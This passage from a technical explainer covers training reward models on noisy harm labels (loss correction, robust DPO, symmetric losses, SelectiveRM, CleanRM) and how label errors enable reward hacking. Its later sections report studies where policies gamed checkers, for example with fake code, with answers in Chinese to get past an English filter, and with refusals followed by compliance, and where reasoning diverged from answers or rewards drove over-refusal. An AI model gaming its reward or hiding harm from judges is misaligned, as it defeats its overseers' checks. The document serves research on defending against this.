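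Individual labels can have very different losses from that average. At a score of 0.99, the loss is −0.53 for a "harmful" label and 4.88 for a "safe" one. The negative loss is a problem because $C_1$ falls without limit as the score approaches 1. If a text had many labels, the occasional "safe" one would offset this, but most texts have only one. A large reward model can therefore memorise the "harmful" labels, including the 350 false alarms, and keep lowering its training loss by pushing their scores towards 1. Stopping training early helps, as does using squared error, for which $C_1$ never falls below −0.118.

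Another version, called forward correction, avoids negative losses by adjusting the prediction. If the model's probability of harm is $p$, the probability of a "harmful" label is $(1-m)p + f(1-p)$, or $0.85p + 0.05$ in the running example. Training compares this number with the observed label. A score of 1 corresponds to a 90% chance of a "harmful" label, which is the rate at which the labeller marks harmful responses as harmful, so training does not push the score down for those responses.

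### Wrong error rates and small denominators

Suppose the team uses estimated rates $\hat m$ and $\hat f$ that differ from the true ones. The average corrected loss on a harmful response is then

$$(1+d)L_1 - dL_0, \qquad d = \frac{\hat m - m}{1-\hat m-\hat f}.$$

If the estimated miss rate is too low, $d$ is negative and some of the noise remains, while an estimate that is too high makes the loss reward exaggerated certainty. The audit in the running example put the miss rate between about 7% and 13%. At 7%, $d$ is −0.034, and the best score for a plainly harmful response is 0.97, still much better than the 0.90 from uncorrected training. At 13%, $d$ is 0.037, which does little harm if the team caps the scores. An ordinary audit is therefore accurate enough for this purpose if the same rates apply to every topic.

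The average error rates of 10% and 5% do not apply to medicine, where the labeller misses 70% of harmful responses. If the team uses these averages to correct the medical labels, the best score for a harmful medical response is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.30 without correction.

The right rates for medicine are $m = 0.70$ and $f = 0.05$, which give a denominator of only 0.25. The corrected loss for a medical "harmful" label is then $3.8L_1 - 2.8L_0$. This loss is right on average, but the dataset has only 80 such labels, and the correction also magnifies the 20 that are false alarms. The small denominator magnifies mistakes in the rates too. Overestimating the miss rate by ten percentage points gives a $d$ of 0.67 in medicine, compared with 0.13 for the whole dataset. Having people check the 520 medical "safe" labels would be more reliable than correcting the loss for their errors.

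### Robust DPO for labels on pairs

If a label says that response A is better than response B, swapping the two responses reverses it. A natural first assumption is therefore that errors are equally likely in both directions. Setting $m$ and $f$ to the same flip rate $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,\ell(B \succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This is the loss used in robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024 for direct preference optimisation. The loss also works for a reward model trained under the Bradley–Terry model.

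*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares how much weight different losses give each pair's gradient. In ordinary DPO, the weight is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the labelled preference, so it shrinks as the model learns the pair. Robust DPO adds a constant, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, to $1-p$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels that are flipped. The constant is 0.125 with 10% of labels flipped, but with 40% it is 2, twice the maximum of $1-p$. It applies to flipped and correct pairs alike, however well the model has learned them.

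### Symmetric losses

Some losses tolerate random flips without any estimate of the flip rate. Let $z$ be the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other one. A loss is symmetric if

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

for some constant $K$. The sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = 1/(1+e^{z})$, is an example, with $K = 1$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped at random, the expected loss is

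$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K.$$

If a loss function's values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, flipping every label with equal probability only rescales the expected loss and adds a constant. The reward model with the lowest expected loss on the clean labels then also has the lowest on the noisy ones, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. The usual logistic loss lacks this property.

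*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) extends the argument to one-sided errors on pairs. Suppose the response shown first is truly better in 80% of pairs, and the annotator labels all of those correctly but mislabels half of the other 20%. Then 10% of labels are wrong, and all of the errors favor the first response. Because swapping the responses in a pair reverses both its label and its score difference, we can shuffle the order at random without changing the loss. After shuffling, the error rate is 10% whichever response is truly better.

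This argument is convincing for a bias towards whichever response comes first. It is weaker for the paper's other example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to those of an older model. A reward model can recognise GPT-4's style in the text and learn to reward it, so the errors are no longer random relative to the model's input. The paper acknowledges that its theory does not cover noise that depends on the text.

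Single harm labels have no pair to shuffle, so the two error rates stay separate. With a symmetric loss, harmful responses keep $1-2m$ of their weight and safe ones keep $1-2f$, which are 0.8 and 0.9 in the running example. The balance between the classes changes slightly, but training still pushes the model towards the right answer for both. But for medicine, $1-2m$ is −0.4, so training on harmful responses pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

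Symmetric losses preserve the ranking of responses but not the size of the differences, so a team can't read the score as a probability of harm. If 60% of labels on some kind of response are "harmful", the sigmoid loss is lowest at a score of 1, not 0.6. The sigmoid loss also has a small gradient when the model gives the observed label a low probability. At a probability of 1%, the gradient's magnitude is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also stop the model from learning from correct labels that contradict its early predictions.

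Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the model had to prefer the larger number. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 69% with the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric, and 58% with the logistic loss, which is not. The sigmoid loss was slightly better even without added noise. But symmetry alone does not make a loss a good choice. The unhinged loss, which is symmetric and linear, reached only 78% on clean labels, compared with 90% for the logistic loss.

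They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 20,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each of the model's responses was more helpful than a reference response. On HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, the model won 82.1% of comparisons when trained with the sigmoid loss and 79.6% with ordinary DPO. It won 79.7% with robust DPO, even though the researchers had given that method the true flip rate.

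### Two reward models that filter for each other

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) adapts co-teaching to reward models. In co-teaching, two networks choose low-loss examples for each other. The paper's method, collaborative reward modelling, sorts the response pairs from easy to hard before each pass through the data, using the difference between the two responses' scores. This keeps the two models at a similar level when they reach the difficult pairs. Within each batch, each model drops a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest loss, and passes the rest to the other model.

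When 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF were flipped at random, a standard reward model scored 64.4% on RewardBench and a collaborative reward model scored 74.4%. The paper also measured how much each part of the collaborative method added.

| Training method, with 40% of labels flipped | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 64.4% |
| One model that filters its own data | 67.6% |
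| One model with sorted data and no filtering | 71.5% |
| Two models that filter for each other, unsorted | 72.3% |
| Two models with sorted data | 74.4% |

Sorting alone, without filtering, produced most of the gain, which is surprising for a method built around peer review. A model that filtered its own data did much worse than two models that filtered for each other, probably because it kept examples whose labels matched its mistakes. Detection of flipped pairs improved less than accuracy did. Among the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, 83% were flipped under the collaborative method and 78% under standard training.

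A team has to choose how much data to drop. In these tests, dropping 30% worked best at the highest noise level, and dropping only 10% lowered accuracy to 69.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest having people or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the error rate. Training took about 2.6 times as much computation as training a single model, but the team needs to keep only one of the two models afterwards.

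Like other small-loss methods, it cannot catch mistakes that both models have learned.

### A separate flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues designed a loss for errors that depend on the text, released in December 2025 and called flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). It is a forward correction in which each pair has its own flip probability $\varepsilon_x$:

$$-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big].$$

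A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, their predictability under the language model, and the difference between its scores for them. Training alternates between the regression and the language model.

The estimated flip probability changes how much the language model learns from a pair. At zero, training is ordinary DPO. At 0.5, the label carries no information, so the pair has no effect. Above 0.5, the label is probably wrong, so training pushes towards the opposite preference. Robust DPO cannot adjust for individual pairs because it applies one flip rate to all of them.

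The table compares the three approaches with ordinary training and robust DPO. The figures are percentages and can be compared only within a row because the tests differ between rows.

| Method and measure | Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Robust DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid loss, win rate on HH-RLHF | 20% | 81.8 | 81.6 | 84.4 |
| | 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| Collaborative reward modelling, average accuracy on five tests | 20% | 67.8 | 70.0 | 74.2 |
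| | 40% | 62.8 | 62.3 | 68.2 |
| FA-DPO, accuracy on UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| | 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

Robust DPO helped in two of the three studies when 20% of the labels were flipped, but in none of them at 40%. In the sigmoid-loss study, the flips were random and robust DPO was given their true rate, so its assumptions held exactly. It still did no better than ordinary DPO. One reason may be that random flips preserve the order of the responses on average even without a correction. The correction would then mostly restore the size of the score differences while making training noisier.

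On another dataset, FA-DPO's accuracy was 98.8% with 40% of the labels flipped, compared with 58.6% for ordinary DPO. Much of this advantage probably comes from the way Xu and colleagues simulated the errors. They scored each pair with a logistic model of the same features and flipped the labels of pairs that scored above 0.8. FA-DPO then fitted a logistic model to the lengths alone, which is very similar to the rule that had produced the errors. A real labeller's mistakes depend on meaning as well as length.

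The test without added flips is more informative about real data. On the full UltraFeedback training set, FA-DPO raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the policy's win rate stayed at about 67%. The method also uses no checked labels to distinguish mislabelled pairs from difficult ones, and the proof that it finds the right flip probabilities assumes that the language model's preferences are already accurate. A team that has audited some of its labels could fit $\varepsilon_x$ to those instead, and include features such as topic and tone.

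### Leaving suspicious labels unmatched

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues published in May 2026, selects which labels to ignore during training. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of rearranging one distribution into another with the least total movement. Here one distribution pairs texts with their observed labels, and the other pairs the same texts with the reward model's predictions.

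1. Turn each response into an embedding $z_i$ with a frozen language model.
2. Let the reward model predict a score $\hat r_j$ for every response.
3. Calculate the cost of matching each label $r_i$ with each prediction, $C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$. The cost is low if the two texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction.
4. Find the cheapest way to match a share $\kappa$ of the labels, and leave the rest unmatched.
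5. Update the reward model on the matched labels only, and repeat.

Suppose four responses give nearly identical instructions for diluting bleach. Three have "safe" labels (0) and one has a "harmful" label (1), and the model predicts harm scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The distances between the texts are negligible, so the matching depends almost entirely on the squared error between labels and scores. Matching the three "safe" labels to the lowest scores gives errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, and matching the "harmful" label to the remaining score gives 0.49. If the plan has to match every label, training pushes that remaining score up towards 1. If $\kappa$ is 0.75, only three of the four labels are matched, and the "harmful" label is left out and has no effect.

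The best $\kappa$ in the paper's tests was roughly one minus the error rate, which would be 0.935 in the running example. The team therefore needs to estimate the overall error rate, but not separate rates for misses and false alarms.

In the paper's main test, the researchers flipped some of the training labels, and SelectiveRM raised $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.642 to 0.772. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the model's scores explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.) Most of the gain came from the partial matching, which leaves some labels out. $R^2$ was 0.751 with partial matching but no text similarity, and 0.710 with text similarity but no omitted labels.

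The theory behind SelectiveRM bounds the error only on the examples it keeps. It also assumes that correct labels agree better with similar texts than wrong labels do, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the noise is systematic. In the running example, SelectiveRM could ignore the 60 correct "harmful" medical labels and keep the 140 misses.

### Estimating error rates for each text from a clean set

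CleanRM, released by Pan and colleagues in October 2026, keeps all the labels and corrects each one with its own error rates. It estimates these rates by comparing the noisy data with a small clean set.

A small network first predicts a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each text. In harm terms, CleanRM then converts each observed label $y$ (1 for "harmful", 0 for "safe") into a recovered label:

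$$\hat y^* = \frac{y - \hat f(x)}{1 - \hat m(x) - \hat f(x)}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single label. If 10% of harmful responses are labeled "safe" and 5% of safe responses are labeled "harmful", a "harmful" label becomes 1.118 and a "safe" label becomes −0.059. Neither value is a valid probability, but the corrected labels average 1 over harmful responses and 0 over safe ones.

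CleanRM then uses optimal transport to compare the recovered labels with the checked labels on similar texts, and adjusts the predicted error rates to reduce the mismatch. In the running example, only 80 of the 600 medical responses are labeled "harmful". With the average error rates, the recovered labels would imply that about 10% of medical responses are harmful. In the checked labels, the share would be a third, so the network has to predict a higher miss rate for medicine. With the true miss rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 5%, the recovered labels also average a third.

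A miss rate of 60% with no false alarms would produce the same average, so matching averages within a topic cannot determine both rates. The proof that CleanRM finds the right rates therefore needs a stronger assumption, in effect that the transport matches harmful texts to harmful checked examples and safe texts to safe ones. CleanRM then trains the reward model with the corrected loss $C_1$ or $C_0$ for each text.

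Pan and colleagues compared CleanRM with ordinary training and 20 other methods on three datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF is the most relevant to harm labels because the task was to predict whether a response's harm was high or low in severity.

| Method | What it relies on | $R^2$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Noisy labels as they are | 0.652 | 0.086 |
| Co-teaching | Two networks that exchange low-loss examples | 0.685 | 0.078 |
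| HOC | One transition matrix, estimated from neighbours | 0.689 | 0.077 |
| GLC | One transition matrix, estimated from a clean set | 0.702 | 0.074 |
| SelectiveRM | Partial transport, no clean set | 0.769 | 0.057 |
| TrainRef | A clean set used as a reference | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| CleanRM | Error rates for each text, from a clean set | 0.803 | 0.049 |

CleanRM also had the highest $R^2$ on the other two datasets, which cover helpfulness and general quality. TrainRef is the fairest comparison because it also uses clean labels. When the researchers repeated the PKU-SafeRLHF test with four other base models, CleanRM's $R^2$ lead over TrainRef shrank from 0.032 to between 0.010 and 0.017. Several methods, including TrainRef, beat CleanRM on mean absolute error, which penalises large mistakes less heavily than $R^2$ does. The published comparison gives no margins of error, so the ranking of the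 best few methods is uncertain.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, supports both CleanRM's corrected loss and its separate error rates for each text. The full method reached an $R^2$ of 0.803 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Using a single error rate for all texts lowered this to 0.689, and replacing the corrected loss with forward correction lowered it to 0.735. The single-rate version also used the same rate for misses and false alarms, so a team that estimates those two rates separately might do better than 0.689 without estimating rates for each text.

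### What happened to the trained policy

The researchers then used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and tested it on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The share of safe responses was 66.5% with the uncorrected reward model, 72.7% with SelectiveRM, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. When they trained a Llama model instead, the share rose from 52.2% to 69.6%.

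This is useful evidence that better labels lead to a safer policy, but the test counts every refusal as safe and doesn't measure over-refusal. Part of the gain could therefore come from a policy that refuses more requests of all kinds. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, judged the responses, and its errors would affect the scores. Training also lasted only 20 updates, partly to avoid over-optimising the reward.

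The researchers simulated the label noise in the CleanRM experiments by training a reward model on the clean labels and using its predictions to set how likely each label was to be flipped. This is more realistic than flipping labels at random, but a real labeller can have blind spots that these predictions do not reflect. The simulated errors may also be easy for CleanRM to find, because its error-rate network uses the same kind of embeddings as a reward model.

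CleanRM also had a large clean set. The researchers reserved 5% of the training data, with labels that were correct by construction. In further tests, $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF stayed above 0.80 even with only a fifth of that set, but this was still 1% of 118,251 samples, or about 1,200 labels. In the running example, even a random 5% would contain only about 30 medical responses, ten of them harmful, which is too few to estimate a miss rate well.

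The comparison between SelectiveRM and CleanRM is not independent either. Licheng Pan, Zhixuan Chu, Yuan Lu and Hao Wang worked on both papers, which use the same three datasets and a similar set-up. A test by another group on a real labeller's mistakes would be more informative than one on another simulated dataset.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on how many labels people have checked and how the errors are distributed. The sizes below are rough guides for a dataset of about 10,000 single harm labels.

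| Checked labels | Errors spread evenly within each class | Errors vary with the text, but most similar texts have correct labels | Most labels in some group are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sigmoid loss | Collaborative filtering, or SelectiveRM with a guessed error rate | Audit first, because these methods would reinforce the errors |
| A few hundred | Loss correction with one miss rate and one false-alarm rate | SelectiveRM, with the error rate from the audit | Relabel the group |
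| A few thousand | Loss correction | CleanRM | Relabel the group, or try CleanRM if there are too many such groups to relabel |

A team without checked labels cannot tell which column describes its data, so a small audit is more useful than a more sophisticated loss. If the audit finds that error rates differ between a few known topics, the team can estimate the rates separately for each topic and use the ordinary correction. This is simpler than CleanRM and easier to inspect. It works as long as the two error rates in each topic sum to well below 1. At a sum of 0.5, the correction already doubles the effect of any mistake in the rates, and relabelling becomes more attractive.

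CleanRM needs a clean set that represents the whole dataset, so a team has to weight the labels from an audit that oversampled medicine.

For labels on pairs, the sigmoid loss is a sensible first alternative to ordinary training because it needs no estimate of the error rate and no extra computation. Robust DPO is worth trying only if the flip rate is low and the team knows it fairly well. CleanRM does not yet have a version for pairs.

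Whichever method a team chooses, it should compare the result with ordinary training on its clean test set.

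## Detecting and limiting reward hacking through label errors

A clean test set shows how well a reward model scores existing responses. But during reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards new responses that the reward model overrates. If this raises the policy's reward without making its responses safer or more useful, the policy is reward hacking.

In the running example, 300 of the 6,950 responses labelled "safe" are harmful (4.3%). Suppose training moves the policy to a style of wording on which the labeller misses half of all harmful responses, and nothing else changes. The labeller now marks 1,500 of the 3,000 harmful responses as "safe", along with the same 6,650 harmless ones, so 18.4% of its "safe" labels are wrong. The team's audit was correct for the earlier responses, but it no longer applies because the policy's wording has changed.

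Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured reward hacking in 2023, using a second, "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As training went on, the score from the first reward model kept rising while the gold score eventually fell, and both followed regular curves. Later studies have examined which errors in a reward cause this failure.

### Errors the policy can learn

If a "safe" label earns a reward of 1 and a "harmful" label earns 0, the running example's error rates cut the average advantage of safe responses over harmful ones from 1 to 0.85. Random errors at these rates weaken the signal without reversing it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty automatic rewards, concludes that random errors mostly slow training. In one experiment it describes, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and a Qwen model still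 improved from 5% to 72% on the test, compared with 76% without the flips. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, so tolerance for random errors varies.

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the response, such as its tone. Suppose the labeller always labels harmful answers as safe when they are written in one polite style. Those answers earn a reward of 1, while safe answers average only 0.95 because the labeller sometimes flags them as harmful. The policy can then gain reward by switching from safe answers to polite harmful ones, even though safe answers still earn more than harmful answers overall. The policy can't exploit random errors this way, because those don't depend on the response.

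In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. In two of the tests, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model solved 85.6% of problems after training with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". "Certainly" fits easily at the start of a correct solution, but to use "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up output.

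Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses with feature $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is how many standard deviations a response's true reward is above its group's average. If four of eight answers to a medical question are safe, the safe ones have an advantage of +1 and the harmful ones −1. If three of the eight are polite and only one of those is safe, then $C = (1-1-1)/3 = -0.33$, so rewarding politeness would favour worse answers than average.

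In the experiments, features that were common from the start and had a negative $C$ led to collapse. Those with a positive $C$ usually led to a plateau, because the model could earn full reward without improving further. Rare features with a negative $C$ tended to disappear. A team could use its audit to make the same calculation for any style it suspects the labeller favours.

The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how well training went. One checker accepted wrong answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Changing it to accept only those on one side reduced its initial error rate but made training worse, because every error then pushed the model in the same direction.

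These errors were artificial, and arithmetic problems have correct answers to check against. But deployed checkers also have persistent errors, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) recommends locating them task by task before training. Checkers can also get worse as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. They add that nobody has directly measured how often a policy exploits such errors as it trains, so an audit of old responses may understate the problem.

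### Wrong labels within the policy's reach

A wrong label can influence reinforcement learning directly only if the policy produces a response that benefits from it. To test how much this matters, Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 800 maths problems, after replacing some of the reference answers with wrong ones (*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, April 2026).

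The researchers called a wrong label "inactive" if the model could not produce the wrong answer. Every attempt at that problem then gets a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from it. They called a wrong label "active" if the model could produce the wrong answer. An attempt that matches the label then gets a higher reward than the others, so training reinforces the mistake. The researchers made active labels during training from the model's own wrong answers, and made inactive labels from text that the model was unlikely to write.

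The table shows average scores on six maths tests. The model scored 24.8 before training.

| Share of wrong labels | Unreachable | Reachable | Reachable, with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Reachable errors did more damage at every error rate, although the difference was small between 30% and 70%. At 90%, they left the model worse than before training. The gap was wider on tests outside mathematics. With half the labels wrong, the model averaged 57.2 on those tests with unreachable errors and 49.1 with reachable ones.

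The last column shows a method that corrects labels during training. On every pass through the data, it records the model's most common answer to each problem. If the share of attempts giving that answer has been rising, and the answer is the most common one over all passes so far, the method replaces the original label with it. Small-loss selection, which can work in ordinary classification, lowered the score at 50% reachable noise from 35.5 to 18.1. In this kind of training, a low loss often means that all the attempts at a problem earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing from them.

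These results suggest that reachable errors are also the more dangerous ones in harm labels. A "safe" label on polite but dangerous medical advice probably matters more than one on a rambling threat that the policy would never write. However, the boundary between reachable and unreachable errors is less sharp than in the definition, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, what matters is how often a response will turn up in training. In each run by Lee and colleagues, about 30,700 responses were to harmful prompts, so a type of response with a probability of one in 1,000 would have appeared about 31 times.

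A reward model also makes the distinction between reachable and unreachable responses less clear, because it can apply what it learned from a response the policy cannot produce to similar ones that the policy does write. The relabelling method does not carry over to harm labels, because a model's most common answer to a maths problem is often correct, but its most common reply to a dangerous request shows only how it usually behaves.

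### What happens when a harm judge supplies the reward

Lee and colleagues looked for reward hacking in safety training itself. In a human-labelled test, their judge, Jev, had passed 30 of 267 harmful responses with at least 93% confidence. They then trained policies against Jev and used other models to decide which responses were harmful. They measured such confident misses as a share of all harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts.

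When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, the second measure, as judged by the guard model Qwen3Guard, fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven of them. In the main Llama run it fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. But the first measure rose in most runs, because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it missed. There was less harm overall, but Jev missed a larger share of what remained. A team that watched only the first measure would have mistaken this for reward hacking.

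Rounding Jev's probabilities to a reward of 0 or 1 was worse, raising confident misses by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs, though the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts. The HarmBench attack success rate still fell from 29% to about 16%, so a team relying on that benchmark would have approved the reward. When WildGuard replaced Jev, confident misses rose significantly in one of two runs according to one reference model, from 0.95% to 2.01%, but in neither run according to the other. Most of the responses behind that increase began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe.

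Human labels make these findings less certain. In an audit of two runs that used Jev's probabilities, people reviewed responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, and judged only 13.3% of them harmful. The reference models had therefore overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold. Nobody audited the runs with rounded rewards or with WildGuard, so the increases there may be partly due to disagreement about borderline answers.

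It also matters which part of the response the judge reads. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) compared the written reasoning of five models with their final answers. On one set of harmful requests, two models gave safe reasoning with an unsafe answer, or the reverse, about a quarter of the time, while another never did. The researchers suspect that rewarding only the answer leaves the reasoning unsupervised. Their comparison of existing models cannot prove this, but a team that shows users the reasoning should have people and judges check it too.

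### How a reward produces over-refusal

Label errors can also cause the opposite failure, over-refusal. In one of the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every answer in English. The models learned to get around this, one of them by answering in Chinese, and then improved at arithmetic because they could not earn reward without solving the problems. In safety training, a policy can usually earn reward more easily by refusing. If the labeller flags most answers that mention a dose, the policy could learn to state doses in a form that the labeller accepts, but refusing earns the reward at once.

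A reward can favour refusal even if no label is wrong. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. After training on it, the smallest model hacked the reward in 42.6% of its responses when the cases were clear-cut and 48.1% when ambiguous ones were included. A reward that also compared the answer with a reference lowered these figures to 25.5% and 30.6%. Larger models hacked less, but 54.9% of the largest model's responses were still worse after training on the first reward. Another model made all these judgements, without human labels.

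The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains the clearest comparison on harm labels. One reward used only the guard's verdict. The hybrid reward began with a helpfulness score from a separate model. It capped that score at −10 if any part of the response was unsafe and at −5 if the response was a refusal. To avoid judging the policy by the guard it had trained on, the Qwen team measured safety with two other models. These are the results without written reasoning:

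| Reward | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals | Wins on a general helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The hybrid reward prevented widespread refusals, but the two judges' safety ratings differ. Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of the hybrid policy's responses unsafe and WildGuard only 1.9%, so WildGuard passed at least 86% of the responses that Qwen3-235B rated unsafe. Before training, the same calculation gives at least 33%. Because these are lower bounds, the share may not have risen, but the remaining harm may have become harder for guard models to detect, as it did for Jev.

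The hybrid reward also increases the incentive to produce harmful answers that the guard misses. Under the guard-only reward, such an answer scores the same as a refusal, but under the hybrid reward it gets its full helpfulness score while a refusal gets −5 at most. Lee and colleagues avoided this by adding a helpfulness term only for harmless and general prompts. Their Llama policies then beat the original model in 59% and 53% of comparisons, up from 23% and 34% without the term, and HarmBench attacks succeeded at most 3.3% of the time. But the term did not reliably prevent over-refusal. The two Qwen policies still refused 70% and 27% of safe prompts that sound alarming, compared with 18% before training.

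### Making the reward more cautious

One defence is to lower the reward where it is uncertain. A team can train several reward models and subtract a penalty for disagreement,

$$\tilde r(x) = \bar r(x) - \lambda\, s(x),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is their average score, $s(x)$ the standard deviation and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose four models give an ordinary safe answer scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.90, and give a strangely worded one 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.71. The strange answer has the higher average, 0.92 against 0.90. With $\lambda = 1$ it drops to 0.80, below the ordinary answer's 0.89, and the policy loses its incentive to write that way.

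If all four models had learned the same error and scored a dangerous answer at 0.97, there would be no penalty. Models trained on the same labels will often make the same error, and even separately developed guards share many mistakes. Of Jev's 30 confident misses, Llama Guard 3 also confidently missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard would have confidently missed about three. An ensemble also costs several times as much to train and run as a single model. Its penalty can increase over-refusal too, because unusual but harmless answers are harder to score than refusals.

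Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into a single model:

1. For each response, the model estimates how strongly each of a set of factors is present. These values cannot be negative, and most are close to zero.
2. A second list, shared by all responses, gives each factor a weight, which also cannot be negative.
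3. The reward is the sum of each factor's strength times its weight, $r = \theta^\top\Phi$.
4. The model treats both lists as probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Training rewards it for predicting the preference labels and penalises it for straying from distributions in which most values are small.

If longer answers are preferred only by chance, the weight on length should shrink towards zero, and the policy will gain little by padding its answers. Duan and colleagues report that the method leads to less over-optimisation than several alternatives. However, it keeps any feature that consistently predicts the labels, so if the labeller nearly always approves polite answers, politeness will keep its weight as if it were a real factor.

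### Filtering responses during training

A team can also keep the reward as it is and train on fewer responses. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PF-PPO. According to the paper's 2024 version, reward models tend to be more reliable for very high and very low scores than for those in between. PF-PPO therefore ranks the responses by reward and trains mostly on the ones from the reliable parts of the ranking.

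To choose which responses to keep, a team calculates $R^2$, here the squared correlation, between the rewards and the true scores of the responses that remain. Suppose six responses have rewards of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, and people judge only the first, second and fourth safe. $R^2$ is 0.58 for all six responses and almost 1 without the third and fourth.

The method raised results on three programming tests by 7.9%, 0.7% and 10.0%, and also helped in mathematics. Harm labels are riskier because confident misses receive some of the highest rewards. If the top response in the example is a miss, $R^2$ after filtering is only 0.29, and the policy trains on the miss with fewer other responses to offset it. For each harm category, a team should choose the filter using human labels on the current policy's highest-scoring responses.

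### Limiting drift

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy makes exploitation slower. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and training runs to its optimum, the new policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A response whose reward is 0.2 higher than another's becomes $e^{0.2/\beta}$ times as likely relative to it. That is a factor of 7.4 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 55 if $\beta$ is 0.05. In the main runs by Lee and colleagues, $\beta$ was 0.001, which would give an astronomical factor, so in practice the number of training steps limited the drift.

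The penalty restrains good changes as much as bad ones, and it offers little protection against harmful behavior that the starting policy already had. Separate safety constraints leave a similar gap, since an agent can satisfy every constraint and still exploit a mistaken reward, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. A strict limit is most useful for giving developers time to check the policy before it has moved far.

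### Relabelling fresh responses

Checking the policy's latest responses addresses the cause more directly, because any error the policy can reach will eventually appear in them. A team can label a sample of these responses, add it to the reward model's training data, retrain the reward model and then continue training the policy. The result depends on which responses the team samples and who labels them.

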